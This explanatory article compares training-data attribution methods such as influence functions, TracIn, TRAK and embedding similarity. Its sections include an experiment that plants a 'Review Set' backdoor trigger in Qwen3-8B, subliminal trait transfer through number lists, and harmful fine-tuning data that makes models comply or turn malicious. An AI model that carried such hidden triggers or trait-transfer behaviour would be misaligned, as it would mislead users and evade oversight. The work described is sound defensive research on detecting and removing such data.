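Li and colleagues trained a classifier on 45,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, 20% of which had wrong labels. They ranked the photographs by how much each seemed to harm the classifier's performance on 5,000 others with trusted labels, then deleted the top tenth and retrained the classifier. The table includes the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is 1 if every mislabelled photograph ranks above all the correctly labelled ones and about 0.20 for a random ranking.

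| Ranking method | AUPRC | Mislabelled images in the top tenth | Change in test accuracy after deletion (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.198 | 20% | −1.7 |
| Representation similarity | 0.216 | 22% | −2.7 |
| TracIn, measuring the loss | 0.349 | 54% | +1.1 |
| TracIn, measuring the correct class's score | 0.602 | 83% | +3.2 |

Similarity was hardly better than chance at finding mislabeled examples, so deleting the examples it flagged mostly removed correctly labeled data. TracIn did much better when it measured the score for the correct class instead of the loss. LiSSA, which approximates an influence function, did better with the loss (0.535) than with the class score (0.421), so neither measure is best for every method.

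Training shapes the network's vectors, so they can contain some information about labels. In VGG-19, one of four networks tested, similarity scored 0.369, although the results varied a lot between runs. But in the main network, similarity did slightly worse than chance when 40% of the labels were wrong.

### The same words in a different context

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger. Li and colleagues planted one in Qwen3-8B by fine-tuning it on 5,000 science questions. The 500 harmful examples had the heading "Review Set", a note that a "calibration protocol" was active, and a wrong answer. Another 500 had the same kind of note under the heading "Practice Set", but with the right answer. The other 4,000 had no note. When a new question had both the note and the "Review Set" heading, the model gave the planted wrong answer 80.9%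 of the time. When the note appeared under "Practice Set", the model was right about 95% of the time.

The researchers then deleted 500 examples at a time and retrained.

| Examples deleted | Share of harmful examples deleted | Share of harmless examples with the trigger deleted | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 11% | 10% | 80.9% |
| Chosen by representation similarity | 49% | 21% | 56.8% |
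| Chosen by TracIn, measuring loss on the response | 50% | 3% | 56.3% |
| Chosen by TracIn, measuring the answer's score | 84% | 0.1% | 5.3% |
| All harmless examples with the trigger | 0% | 100% | 81.1% |
| All harmful examples | 100% | 0% | 5.0% |

Similarity matching selected harmless examples with the query's trigger about twice as often as random choice did. Yet deleting all 500 of those examples had no effect on the attack. They presumably taught the model when to ignore the note, which is a different behaviour.

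Ranking by similarity also found almost half of the harmful examples, so it was still useful. Deleting the examples it selected lowered the attack's success on average, but the results varied so widely over three runs that the average is a poor estimate of any single run.

Similarity fails here partly because it doesn't depend on the answer. Its AUPRC for finding the harmful examples was 0.49 whether the query used the wrong answer or the right one. TracIn's score fell from 0.87 to 0.06 when the query used the right answer instead, as it should, since the harmful examples don't make the right answer more likely.

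The experiment doesn't show that gradient methods in general beat similarity. Deleting the examples TRAK chose left the attack's success rate at about 80%, whichever of four behaviours TRAK measured. On Llama-3.1-8B, the best version of TracIn ranked 19% of the harmless trigger examples in its top tenth, compared with 15% for similarity.

### The method instead of the answer

If a model correctly works out (7 − 4) × 7, a search may find a training document that contains "7 − 4 = 3". The model might have copied that step, but it could also have learned subtraction from documents with other numbers. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues investigated which documents such answers depend on in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). They used EK-FAC to rank 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion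 parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical questions on simple arithmetic, the slope of a line or linear equations.

The researchers looked for the answers in the 500 most influential documents for each question.

| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Mathematical questions with the answer in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 7.4% |
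| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |

The data did contain some of the answers. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, a search of part of the collection found documents that contained the result of a step but weren't in the top 500. These documents would be close matches for the model's working, yet the method gave them relatively little influence.

Many of the influential documents instead showed how to solve the problem. For the slope questions, documents that explained the calculation in code or mathematical notation appeared in the top 100 for 16 of 20 questions with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger one. One was a JavaScript function that took the coordinates of two points and returned the equation of the line through them. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the others, even though the numbers differed. This pattern mostly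 disappeared for control questions that looked similar but required no reasoning, so shared wording doesn't fully explain it. Some of the correlation seemed to come from how the models set out their steps.

These documents still resemble the questions in some ways. For example, a search for "slope" might well have found the JavaScript function. Matches that share a question's numbers or answer are the misleading ones, and they also look most like a source to someone checking whether the model copied.

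Ruis and colleagues didn't retrain the models without the documents they found. They did test the method on fine-tuning data, where removing the documents it ranked highly reduced accuracy more than removing random ones. They also acknowledge that the models might instead have relied on rare documents outside their sample of 5 million, which was a small part of the training data. They think this is unlikely because the tasks were so simple and the influential documents so relevant.

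### Influence with no visible resemblance

Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait from one language model to another through data that seems unrelated to the trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues first reported it in 2025. In the usual experiment, researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves a certain animal, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any response that contains anything other than numbers and separators. They then fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining lists, without telling it about the animal, and ask the student to name its favourite animal.

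*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) repeated this with Qwen2.5-7B, using 10,000 responses for each dataset. Before fine-tuning, the model's answers mentioned wolves 8.9% of the time. After fine-tuning on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, this rose to as much as 50.4% with Qwen's standard opening instructions, and 97.9% with instructions that called the model ChatGPT. Searching the fine-tuning data for "wolf" would find nothing, and there is no obvious reason an embedding model would place a list of numbers near a question about animals.

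Cloud and colleagues found that the effect did not occur when the teacher and student came from different base models. Training on the numbers therefore seems to change the student's parameters in a way that produces the trait only if the student started out like the teacher, rather than teaching a hidden message that any model could learn. The same list of numbers can influence one model's choice of animal and not another's, even though its similarity to the question, as measured by an outside embedding model, is the same in both cases.

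Subliminal learning can also be fragile. Nief and colleagues found the effect with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed, but it disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also largely disappeared when they tested the student without the standard opening instructions it had seen during fine-tuning, and the rate for wolves fell from 50.4% to 12.9%. They call subliminal learning an artifact of LoRA and the training context. But Cloud and colleagues found stronger and more consistent effects through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose training method isn't public, so this explanation may not apply to those models.

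Influence methods should have an advantage here, because they don't require the data to look relevant. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, with three animals on each of three models. They scored whole number lists and individual tokens by their estimated influence on the student's choice of animal, then trained new students on only the highest-scoring or only the lowest-scoring parts.

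The best result was for a preference for dogs in Qwen2.5-3B. The 30% of lists that EK-FAC ranked highest were enough to produce the full preference, and so were the top 10% of individual tokens. For elephants in the same model, the high-scoring and low-scoring data had much more similar effects. To compare all nine cases, the researchers trained students on the top and bottom tenths of the data. They divided the difference in how often the two groups named the animal by the total effect of fine-tuning:

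separation = (rate after training on top tenth − rate after training on bottom tenth) / (rate after training on all data − rate before training)

For individual tokens, EK-FAC's separation ranged from 0.25 to 1.30. For whole lists, it was indistinguishable from zero in three of the nine cases. A simpler method, cosine similarity between gradients, often had no detectable effect. In some cases the tokens EK-FAC ranked lowest produced the preference about as strongly as those it ranked highest, and the researchers don't know why.

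Another approach usually worked better than EK-FAC for individual tokens. It identifies the places in the lists where teachers with different favourite animals would have written different numbers. It requires those other teachers, and therefore some idea of the trait to look for, which someone investigating an unexpected preference in a real model probably wouldn't have.

### Pictures that look alike

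The training images that look most like a generated picture are the most obvious candidates for its source. In *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2025) argue that ranking images by the similarity of their vectors often performs poorly because it ignores how the model behaves. Gradient methods take the model into account, but they need full access to it, which people outside a company may not have.

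Dai and Gifford (2024), in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, compared how closely training images resembled a generated image with how much removing them changed it. They trained an image generator on 384 small images, then trained 384 more generators, each with a different image replaced by a black square. Every generator started from the same parameters and was trained on the data in the same order. For each of 1,024 generated images, the researchers listed the eight training images closest to it in pixel values and the eight whose removal changed it most. The two lists shared at least one image in 283 cases, compared with 159 expected by chance. In the other 72%, none of the eight closest images was among the eight most influential.

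Pixel distance is a crude measure, and changing a single image might also alter training in ways that have little to do with its content. But Dai and Gifford found a similar overlap in a second experiment that didn't require retraining. They built a generator out of several smaller models, each trained on a different part of the data, and averaged their outputs. They removed an image's influence by switching off every model that had trained on it. The two lists overlapped in 272 cases in this experiment.

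They also turned those models down slightly and used the resulting change in the picture to estimate the effect of switching them off. This estimate agreed with resemblance far more often, in 838 of the 1,024 cases. An influence function also uses a very small change to estimate the effect of removing a training example, so its agreement with a matching method may likewise overstate how well resemblance predicts the effect of removal.

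Some ways of measuring resemblance are much better than others. Zhao and colleagues compare small patches of a generated picture with patches of the training images, after adding noise to the generated picture. The weight of a training patch u for a noisy patch x is

weight(u) = exp(−‖x − a × u‖² / 2s²) / (sum of the same expression over all training patches)

where a is the factor by which adding noise shrinks the original image, and s² is the variance of the noise. A training image's score adds up the weights of its best-matching patches across the picture, averaged over several noise levels. The formula comes from a theory of how an ideal diffusion model would remove noise if it could see only one small area at a time. The method never uses the trained model, so it is still a form of matching. Yet it came close to gradient methods in tests of influence, and did much better than earlier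 methods that don't use the model. A picture may resemble no training image as a whole but depend on parts of many.

*GUDA* (2026) also gives mixed results for similarity. It estimates the effect of removing whole groups of images, such as all those in one artistic style. It was much better than visual similarity at identifying the most influential style, but on CIFAR-10 similarity did better than both TRAK and D-TRAK.

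### The case for visual similarity

Singla, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Efficient Baseline for Data Attribution on Images*, argue that earlier researchers dismissed similarity too quickly because they had used the wrong vectors. Singla and colleagues trained a separate network, without labels, to recognize altered versions of the same photograph, and used its vectors instead of a classifier's. They ranked CIFAR-10 training images by similarity to a test image, considering only images of the same class.

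For each of 100 test images, the researchers looked for the smallest number of top-ranked training images they could remove to make new classifiers get the test image wrong. With similarity rankings, removing up to 1,280 images was enough for 55% of the test images, compared with 28% for TRAK with 20 models and 31% for datamodels based on 10,000 models. Similarity needed only one model. When the researchers changed labels instead of removing images, fewer than 30 changes were enough for 47% of the test images with similarity, close to the 50% for datamodels based on 300,000 models.

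This is good evidence that visually similar images affect a classifier's decisions. It doesn't contradict the experiment with wrong labels, because Singla and colleagues used the labels to consider only images of the right class. This excluded images that resembled the test image but would have taught the classifier a different answer. When they ranked images from every class, the method worked less well.

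The removals were also large. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so removing 1,280 takes away about a quarter of them. Removing almost any 1,280 images with the same label might have changed the predicted class of some test images. Removing the same number at random from that class would show how much the choice of images mattered.

Similarity did much worse at predicting the effects of arbitrary changes to the data. Its linear datamodeling score was 0.08, compared with 0.22 for TRAK with 100 models and 0.56 for datamodels based on 300,000 models. Those datamodels also did better in the removal test. Singla and colleagues consider removal the more useful test for understanding a particular mistake. That seems reasonable, but dividing credit among all the training images would require scores that predict other changes too.

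### When a close match is good evidence

A match is good evidence of a cause when the model would have been very unlikely to produce the output without that text. Suppose a page contains a random ten-digit reference number that appears nowhere else, and a model trained on the page gives the number 10% of the time. A model that had never seen the number would guess it correctly, on average, once in 10 billion attempts. The page therefore makes the output a billion times as likely. For the same reason, a shared mistake is better evidence than a correct sum, which a capable model would probably produce with or without the text.

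The text must also be rare in the training data, including in slightly altered forms. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that a model can often complete a passage when its data contains no exact copy, but rarely when it contains no near-duplicates either. If a model reproduces a long, unpredictable passage, it is therefore fairly safe to conclude that the output depended on some copy or near-copy. Attributing the output to one document requires checking that the data contains no other copies or near-copies, and that the words weren't in the prompt or in a web page the model looked up while answering.

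The match should include whatever one is trying to explain. When a model gives a wrong answer, a training example with the same question and the same wrong answer is much better evidence of the cause than one with only the same question. In the backdoor experiment, the heading also mattered.

Resemblance is also better evidence of influence when the model learned from very little data. Dai and Gifford found that the training images with the most estimated influence looked like the generated picture when the training set was small, but less so when it was large. *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2023) tested generators that had been trained further on a few known images. It found that general-purpose image vectors identified those images at rates well above chance, but warns that visual similarity is not the same as influence.

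Even a rare phrase is evidence only about the source of the part of the output that contains it. If a model's essay includes an unusual sentence that also appears in a novel, the sentence very probably came from the novel or a quotation of it, but the essay's argument may depend on different texts.

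## When influence estimates fail and matching does better

A formula based on a sound definition of influence can still pick out the wrong training examples. In some tests, methods that only look for shared words or similar vectors found the responsible examples far more reliably.

### Accuracy that varies with the network

Koh and Liang had shown that influence functions could work for one small neural network. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested how far this result extends. They began with networks small enough that they could calculate the Hessian exactly, trained on Iris, a set of flower measurements. They compared the influence estimates with the results of leaving out training examples and continuing to train. The rank correlation was 0.97 when training included weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, but 0.51 without it. Widening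 the network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it.

These errors didn't come from approximating the Hessian. Basu and colleagues found that curvature increased with network depth, and they think this makes it less accurate to extrapolate from a tiny change in a training example's weight to its full removal. The figures are rough, since they cover only one test example and the most influential sixth of a very small dataset.

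Later researchers questioned whether influence estimates should be judged against retraining. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) re-examined the metrics and procedures behind findings that influence functions are fragile. Bae and colleagues argued that retraining measures something different from what influence functions estimate, and Mlodozeniec and colleagues called retraining results noisy. Basu and colleagues had themselves found this noise on ImageNet. But these explanations still don't show whether influence estimates for a new network are accurate.

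### Tracing invented facts

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* introduces CATT, the Controlled Attribution Benchmark, in which researchers know where a model learned each fact. In the main task, each fact is about an invented function that returns the same value for every input number. The researchers gave every function and value a new token, so the model they fine-tuned, Qwen3.5-4B, couldn't have seen them in pretraining. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the training documents as tutorials, cheat sheets, test files and other formats. Each of the 50 functions had between 1 and 50 documents.

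Every query had the form "The output of f7(67) is", a wording that the researchers kept out of these documents. In a harder version, they added one distractor for every document, a single line in the query's exact wording that ended in the right value but named a different function. The table shows recall, the share of a function's documents that a method ranked at the top.

| Method | 1 document per fact | 10 documents | 50 documents | 50 documents, with distractors |
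|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| TRAK, 4,000 numbers per gradient | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| TRAK, 126,976 numbers per gradient | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| Representation similarity | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

A random ranking would score about 0.02, or 0.01 with distractors. Much of TRAK's collapse came from compressing the gradients too far, since the wider version kept about half of its recall, but that version still failed completely with distractors.

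Only word matching did well here. Representation similarity, which compared the vectors for the last token of each text, did much worse than EK-FAC and almost always ranked a query's distractors above its true sources.

### Why BM25 had an easy task

The function's name appears in the query and in every document about that function, but nowhere else, so those documents were easy to find with BM25. The distractors share the rest of the query's wording. BM25's recall may have fallen to 0.89 because a number such as 67 appeared in about 25 of the 2,500 distractors, which made it rarer than the function's name.

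BM25 would have scored just as well if the model had learned nothing. In CATT's other task, the model learns rules for sending objects to one of two queues. For example, a suitcase with a red strap goes to the queue called Birch. With one document per rule, the models barely learned the rules, answering 55% of questions correctly when guessing would give 50%. BM25 still found the text that stated each rule, with a recall of 1.00.

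BM25 doesn't do best on every test of this kind. *Influcoder* reports a test on Pythia-1B, a small language model, in which the methods had to search 5,473 candidate training texts for those that expressed a given fact. On average, BM25's top 50 results included 35% of the right texts, compared with 49% for the cosine similarity of gradients. Sindlinger and colleagues also got mixed results.

### Where the gradient scores went wrong

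To find the source of the errors, the CATT researchers split each document's score into contributions from its tokens. Only a few tokens in a document of about 240 give the function's value. The usual score averages over all the tokens, so hundreds of irrelevant contributions can hide the few that matter, which the researchers call dilution. Averaging also favours the distractors, which are only about 12 tokens long and so have little irrelevant text to dilute their scores.

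The loss causes another problem. Language models usually train on the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token. The researchers compare it with the negative log-odds, −log(p / (1 − p)). The derivative of the first with respect to p is −1/p and that of the second is −1/(p(1 − p)), so

gradient of cross-entropy = (1 − p) × gradient of negative log-odds

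Cross-entropy multiplies the gradient by 0.01 if the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.99, and by 0.5 if the probability is 0.5. Other things being equal, the less certain token therefore gets 50 times as much weight. After successful training, the function's value is one of the tokens the model predicts most confidently, so it contributes almost nothing to the gradient.

TRAK multiplies each document's score by a similar factor, one minus the average probability of its tokens. This factor was below 0.01 for the true sources, which the model had memorized, and between 0.17 and 0.20 for the distractors, which it predicted less well. The distractors therefore got at least about 20 times as much weight, which was enough to rank a distractor first for every query.

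The researchers replaced cross-entropy with the negative log-odds and averaged the scores of only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. They tested both changes on a plain dot product of gradients, with 50 documents per fact and distractors. Recall was 0.01 with neither change, 0.30 with only the top ten tokens, 0.35 with only the new loss, and 1.00 with both. EK-FAC also reached 1.00 with distractors, but TrackStar rose only from 0.03 to 0.13 on average, perhaps because it scales every document's gradient to the same length. On the sorting rules, EK-FAC improved from 0.19 to 0.55, still far behind BM25.

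The new loss removes the factor 1 − p, which reflects how little another training step on a well-learned token would do. The score then gives credit for what the model has already learned, which seems right for a question about origins. But it no longer estimates what happens when an example's weight changes slightly. Testing whether it picks out examples that mattered requires deleting them and retraining the model.

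### Deleting the examples and retraining

The researchers did this with real facts, using the fill-in-the-blank data from Akyürek and colleagues. They fine-tuned a model with 300 million parameters and chose 50 facts it had learned during fine-tuning. The data contained 11,522 examples that stated one of these facts. For each method, the researchers deleted that many examples, retrained the model with several seeds, and compared its accuracy with that of models retrained on all the data.

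| How the deleted examples were chosen | Average share of the examples stating each fact that were deleted | Fall in accuracy on the 50 facts (percentage points) | Fall on other facts of the same kinds (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK, original | 13% | 8 | 4.2 |
| TRAK, log-odds | 24% | 40 | 11.7 |
| EK-FAC, original | 17% | 30 | 10.9 |
| EK-FAC, log-odds and top ten tokens | 28% | 46 | 13.9 |
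| BM25 | 76% | 15 | 2.4 |
| Every example that stated a fact | 100% | 9 | 1.1 |

BM25's choices lowered accuracy by more than the original TRAK's, though the difference is within the margin of error. The paper that introduced TRAK found the opposite, but it combined ten models, while this experiment used one. EK-FAC beat BM25 even without the changes, and with the changes, both gradient methods were far ahead of BM25. The new loss accounted for most of the improvement, since keeping only the top ten tokens added just 2 points for EK-FAC.

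Deleting every statement of the facts lowered accuracy by only 9 points. A method that found all of these statements would get a perfect score on the original benchmark, but deleting the examples it chose would lower accuracy less than deleting EK-FAC's. Some examples the gradient methods chose seem to have taught the model what kind of answer a question needs, since deleting them also hurt its performance on similar facts. The drop on the 50 facts was still about three times as large, so the damage was fairly specific to them.

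### Harmful examples that influence methods missed

*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives stronger evidence for matching, this time using the model's own vectors. The researchers used LoRA to fine-tune the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Mistral. In one task, 20 of the 250 training examples were harmful requests with compliant answers. The researchers took harmful answers from the fine-tuned model and used each method to pick the most influential training example, which was correct if it was one of those 20. In a second task, the correct choice was an example with the same emotion label. In a third, it was an example with the same trigger phrase, out of five possible phrases. The table shows how often each method chose correctly for Llama 2.

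| Method | Harmful example | Same emotion | Same trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product of gradients | 0.1% | 26.7% | 42.6% |
| LiSSA | 0.3% | 27.2% | 42.6% |
| DataInf, an influence approximation for LoRA | 7.3% | 33.2% | 26.0% |
| Representation similarity | 97.7% | 88.5% | 100% |

On the harmful examples, none of the influence methods beat random choice, which would be right 8% of the time. For an answer about insider trading, they picked harmless examples about recycling paper and linear regression, while representation similarity picked an example about stealing someone's identity.

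There is also good evidence that the harmful examples caused the behaviour. Llama 2 complied with 0.5% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmless examples alone and 90% when the data also included the 20 harmful examples, so the influence methods were almost certainly wrong.

The trigger task is less convincing. Examples with the other triggers also taught the model to give harmful answers, so choosing one of them may not be a mistake. A similarity method also has an obvious advantage when the right answer is defined as a text with the same phrase.

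Two of the three explanations Li and colleagues offer for the failures are damping and unreliable gradients. Damping adds a constant to the curvature before dividing by it. If the curvature is close to zero in most directions, this is almost the same as dividing by the constant alone, and the influence function becomes little more than a dot product of gradients. That fits the nearly identical results for LiSSA and the plain dot product. The other explanation is that gradients become unreliable as training nears its end. The accuracy of the influence methods did fluctuate during fine-tuning, while that of representation similarity stayed high.

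Their third explanation is that influence functions measure changes in parameters, which need not correspond to changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmful examples moved the parameters about as far as fine-tuning on harmless ones, but the effects on safety were completely different. This argument is weaker, because an influence function also multiplies the change in parameters by the query's gradient, and so accounts for the direction of the change, which can differ between two changes of the same size.

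The question in the paper's title is about influence functions in general, but the experiments didn't include EK-FAC. Every method tested measured the loss on the response, which had also worked poorly for TracIn in the "Review Set" backdoor experiment.

### Scores that follow the wording

An influence score can itself favour texts that share superficial features with the query. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) attribute this to using a single output as the query. In their example, a model they had fine-tuned on extreme opinions was asked about revenge and recommended buying a weapon, but also mentioned identity checks, privacy and speech laws. When they grouped the influential training data by subject, an ordinary influence function gave prominence to legal terms, tax relief and even food.

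This result may be correct, since the query's loss covers every token in the response, and texts about law may well have made the legal parts more likely. But the researchers wanted to know what had made the model malicious, and the loss on the whole response was a poor measure of maliciousness.

Kowal and colleagues instead measure how strongly the query activates a vector v, a direction in the model's activations associated with malicious behaviour. If a(x) is the model's activations on query x, the score for training example z is

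score = ∇(v · a(x)) · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

They tested this on mixtures of harmless data and harmful data, such as bad medical advice or insecure code, which can make a model malicious on unrelated subjects too. They retrained models either without the examples each method ranked highest or on those examples alone. Concept Influence separated the data better than ordinary influence functions in every case. For insecure code, training on a small, highly ranked subset made the model about ten times as malicious as training on all the data, though the full data had almost no effect.

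A much simpler method skips gradients and scores each training text by v · a(z), which measures how far the text's activations point in the malicious direction. This form of matching took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,161 seconds for an influence function. It worked well when the harmful data resembled the test questions. It sometimes failed completely when the harmful data were mathematics problems with mistakes, and the gradient methods were more reliable on that data.

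The simple method did best on a real dataset of conversations written by volunteers. Fine-tuning on the whole dataset raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its malice score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Fine-tuning on only the 5% that the simple method rated safest also gave an instruction-following score of 67, but a malice score of 0.8. The differences in malice are small, but an engineer cleaning this dataset would have gained nothing by using the influence function, which takes more compute.

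### When deletion works no better than chance

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* tests the most direct prediction of influence functions, that changing an example's weight will change the model's behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned four language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and studied abstention, or declining to answer questions that have no known answer or rest on a false premise. They used EK-FAC to rank the training examples, selected the 2.5% predicted to encourage abstention most and the 2.5% predicted to discourage it most, and retrained after deleting each group or doubling its weight.

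The effects were unstable and sometimes went in the wrong direction. They weren't reliably larger than the effects of doing the same to random examples, and other weights didn't produce a consistent pattern. The researchers then kept each selected question but replaced its answer with a refusal. The table shows how often the retrained models abstained when they should have.

| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Examples ranked as encouraging abstention rewritten | Examples ranked as discouraging abstention rewritten |
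|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35% | 39% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 48% | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42% | 47% | 63% | 49% |
| OLMo2-7B | 47% | 50% | 60% | 63% |

Rewriting the selected examples had a larger effect than rewriting random ones in all four models. Rewriting them to encourage an answer had the opposite effect. The ranking was therefore useful, and it did better overall than TRAK, simpler gradient scores and a method based on the model's internal vectors. Many of the selected examples involved unanswerable questions, such as a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland.

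The same pattern appeared with refusals of harmful requests. On one safety test, OLMo2-7B scored 84% after training on the original data. Deleting the examples that supposedly encouraged refusal lowered the score to 82%, while deleting random examples lowered it to 81%. Rewriting the supposedly encouraging examples to show the model complying lowered it to 42%, compared with 63% for random examples. Rewriting them to encourage refusal made the model safer on several tests, but it also refused many more harmless requests.

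This is a good reason for an engineer who wants to change a model to use influence scores, but it is much weaker evidence about where the model learned the behaviour. Rewriting an answer adds new information to the data, and a question can be a good place to teach a model to abstain even if the original answer didn't teach that. The paper says that rewriting doesn't test the influence function's prediction. Deleting examples does test it, and the deletions gave little sign that the selected examples mattered more than others. EK-FAC's estimates may have been wrong, or the remaining 97.5% of the data may have contained enough examples to teach the same behaviour.

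## When many sources could each have produced the output

Suppose that fifty web pages state the same obscure fact, and that a model learns it if its training data includes at least ten of them. If a developer deletes one page and retrains the model, its answer stays the same, so each page has a leave-one-out influence of zero. The answer changes only if the developer deletes at least 41 pages. A search for the fact returns all fifty pages but doesn't show that any ten would have been enough.

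Influence methods tend to find a smaller share of the documents that state a fact as the number of those documents grows. Better estimates wouldn't fix this, because a document's true influence is zero when the others would have produced the same output without it. Crediting these documents requires a different definition of contribution.

### Two fires and one house

Philosophers call this overdetermination. In a standard example, two fires, each large enough to destroy a house, reach it at the same moment. If a fire is a cause only when the house would have survived without it, then neither fire is a cause, even though the two fires destroyed the house.

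One reply is to remove both fires together. The house would then have survived, so the two fires jointly caused the loss. Removing all fifty pages likewise changes the answer, and *GUDA* estimates such group effects for image generators without full retraining. But someone has to choose the group. If it also contained a soup recipe, removing the whole group would have the same effect, so the test can't show that the recipe was irrelevant.

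The legal scholar Richard Wright defended a test that works for individual causes, called NESS, which counts something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set. Any ten of the fifty pages are sufficient, and nine are not, so every page passes. The soup recipe fails, because any set that is sufficient with it is also sufficient without it. The test matches most people's judgement about the fires, but it gives only a yes or no. A page would pass whether it was one of ten or one of a million, so the test can't be used to decide how to divide a payment.

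The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, does divide the total. It imagines adding the sources one at a time and credits each with the change it makes on arrival, averaged over every possible order:

Shapley value of i = average over all orders of [v(sources before i, plus i) − v(sources before i)]

Here v(S) is the output of a model trained on the sources in S. When the fifty pages are added in random order, only the tenth changes the answer. Each page is equally likely to be tenth, so each gets a share of 1/50, or 0.02, and the shares add up to the whole effect.

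The shares differ when the sources have different roles. Suppose document R teaches a model how to answer a certain type of question, while P and Q each state the fact needed to answer one such question. The model answers correctly if it trains on R and at least one of P and Q. The three documents can be added in six orders. In the two that begin with R, the second document changes the answer, and in the other four, R does.

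| Document | Leave-one-out influence | Passes the NESS test | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 1 | Yes | 0.67 |
| P | 0 | Yes | 0.17 |
| Q | 0 | Yes | 0.17 |

A datamodel's weights also average over many training sets, but they depend on the size of those sets. A page changes the answer only when exactly nine of the other 49 are present. If each of the fifty pages has a 50% chance of inclusion, each page's weight is about four in a million. If the chance is 20%, each weight is 0.14, and the fifty weights add up to 7, although the output can change by only 1. The Shapley value in effect averages over all inclusion rates, so it doesn't require choosing one.

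That average takes a lot of computation. Fifty pages have about a quadrillion possible subsets, and even a rough estimate from a sample of them requires many training runs. An owner can also raise her Shapley share by copying her page. If she posted fifty extra copies, she would have 51 pages out of 100, and her share would rise from 2% to 51%. If all her pages were added together as a single source, her share would be 20%, because she would change the answer whenever fewer than ten others came before her. Deleting duplicates beforehand would help if software could also recognize reworded copies.

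### Generators with parts that switch off

Dai and Gifford argue that any one source matters less to a particular picture as an image generator trains on more data, so pictures from models trained on large datasets often have no individual source. Their evidence comes from diffusion ensembles, which are image generators built from smaller models that researchers can switch off.

Most of the researchers' ensembles have 22 members, and they train a different combination of 11 on each source. There are 705,432 such combinations, so 22 training runs could cover that many sources, while leave-one-out retraining would need a separate run for each. To remove a source, they switch off its 11 members and regenerate the picture from the same starting noise, using the average prediction of the other 11. Every other source keeps at least one member that trained on it, because no two sources have the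 same combination.

They repeat this for every source and record the largest change in the picture, which they call the counterfactual radius. If even that change is imperceptible, no single source made a visible difference. A source can be one image, all the photographs of one celebrity, or all the works of one artist.

*Nature Communications* published an expanded version of Dai and Gifford's 2024 study in August 2026. According to MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026), the expanded study covers 24 ensembles, trained on between 256 and more than 160,000 images from seven public collections. The radius shrank as the training set grew, roughly following an inverse power law, which means that each tenfold increase in data divided the radius by about the same factor. Dai and Gifford call this attribution decay. In the 2024 version, they extrapolated the trend to 100 million images and predicted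 changes too small to see. That is about 600 times the size of their largest training set, so the prediction depends on the trend continuing well beyond their data.

Among 3,731 pictures of handwritten digits made up of only black and white pixels, 14 didn't change at all when a source was removed. These 14 came from an unusual ensemble in which each member was trained on only a tenth of the data. Removing a source therefore switched off about two of the 20 members instead of half of them, so a picture was more likely to stay the same.

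### From no change to no responsibility

Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A source is responsible for an output only if removing that source changes the output.
2. In generators trained on enough data, removing any one image, or all of one artist's images, often makes no noticeable difference.
3. No single source is therefore responsible for those outputs.

The fifty pages are a counterexample to the claim that a piece of data is responsible for an output only if removing it would change the output. Each page contributes to sets of pages that teach the fact, and a model trained on none of the fifty would not know it. Dai defends the claim by saying that if the output stays the same without a piece of data, then "that piece of data didn't affect the output". This is true of each page in the sense that deleting it alone has no effect, but it doesn't follow that the fifty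 had no effect together.

The conclusion can still be true if it means only that nobody can single out one source. Gifford goes further, suggesting that the outputs may "have nothing to do with any individual piece of training data". But under the NESS test, thousands of images could each have contributed to a picture, even if the model would have produced it without any one of them.

Removing a source can also have little effect because the source contributed little. If an output were the average of a million sources, each would contribute a millionth of it, and the contributions would add up to the whole. With the fifty pages, the effects of removing each page alone add up to zero. Removing larger and larger groups of sources could distinguish dilution from redundancy. If influence were diluted, the effect would grow steadily with the size of the group, while if sources were redundant,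 it would stay near zero until few alternatives remained.

Dai and Gifford acknowledged in 2024 that they hadn't removed combinations of sources, which is difficult with their ensembles. Removing two sources typically switches off about three quarters of the members, and if the two sources trained opposite sets of members, it switches off all of them. In one experiment, though, they treated a whole class of images, such as every picture of one digit, as a single source. Removing a class usually made the generators produce it less often, whether they switched off members or retrained. The generators therefore depended on these large groups, even if they could do without almost any single image.

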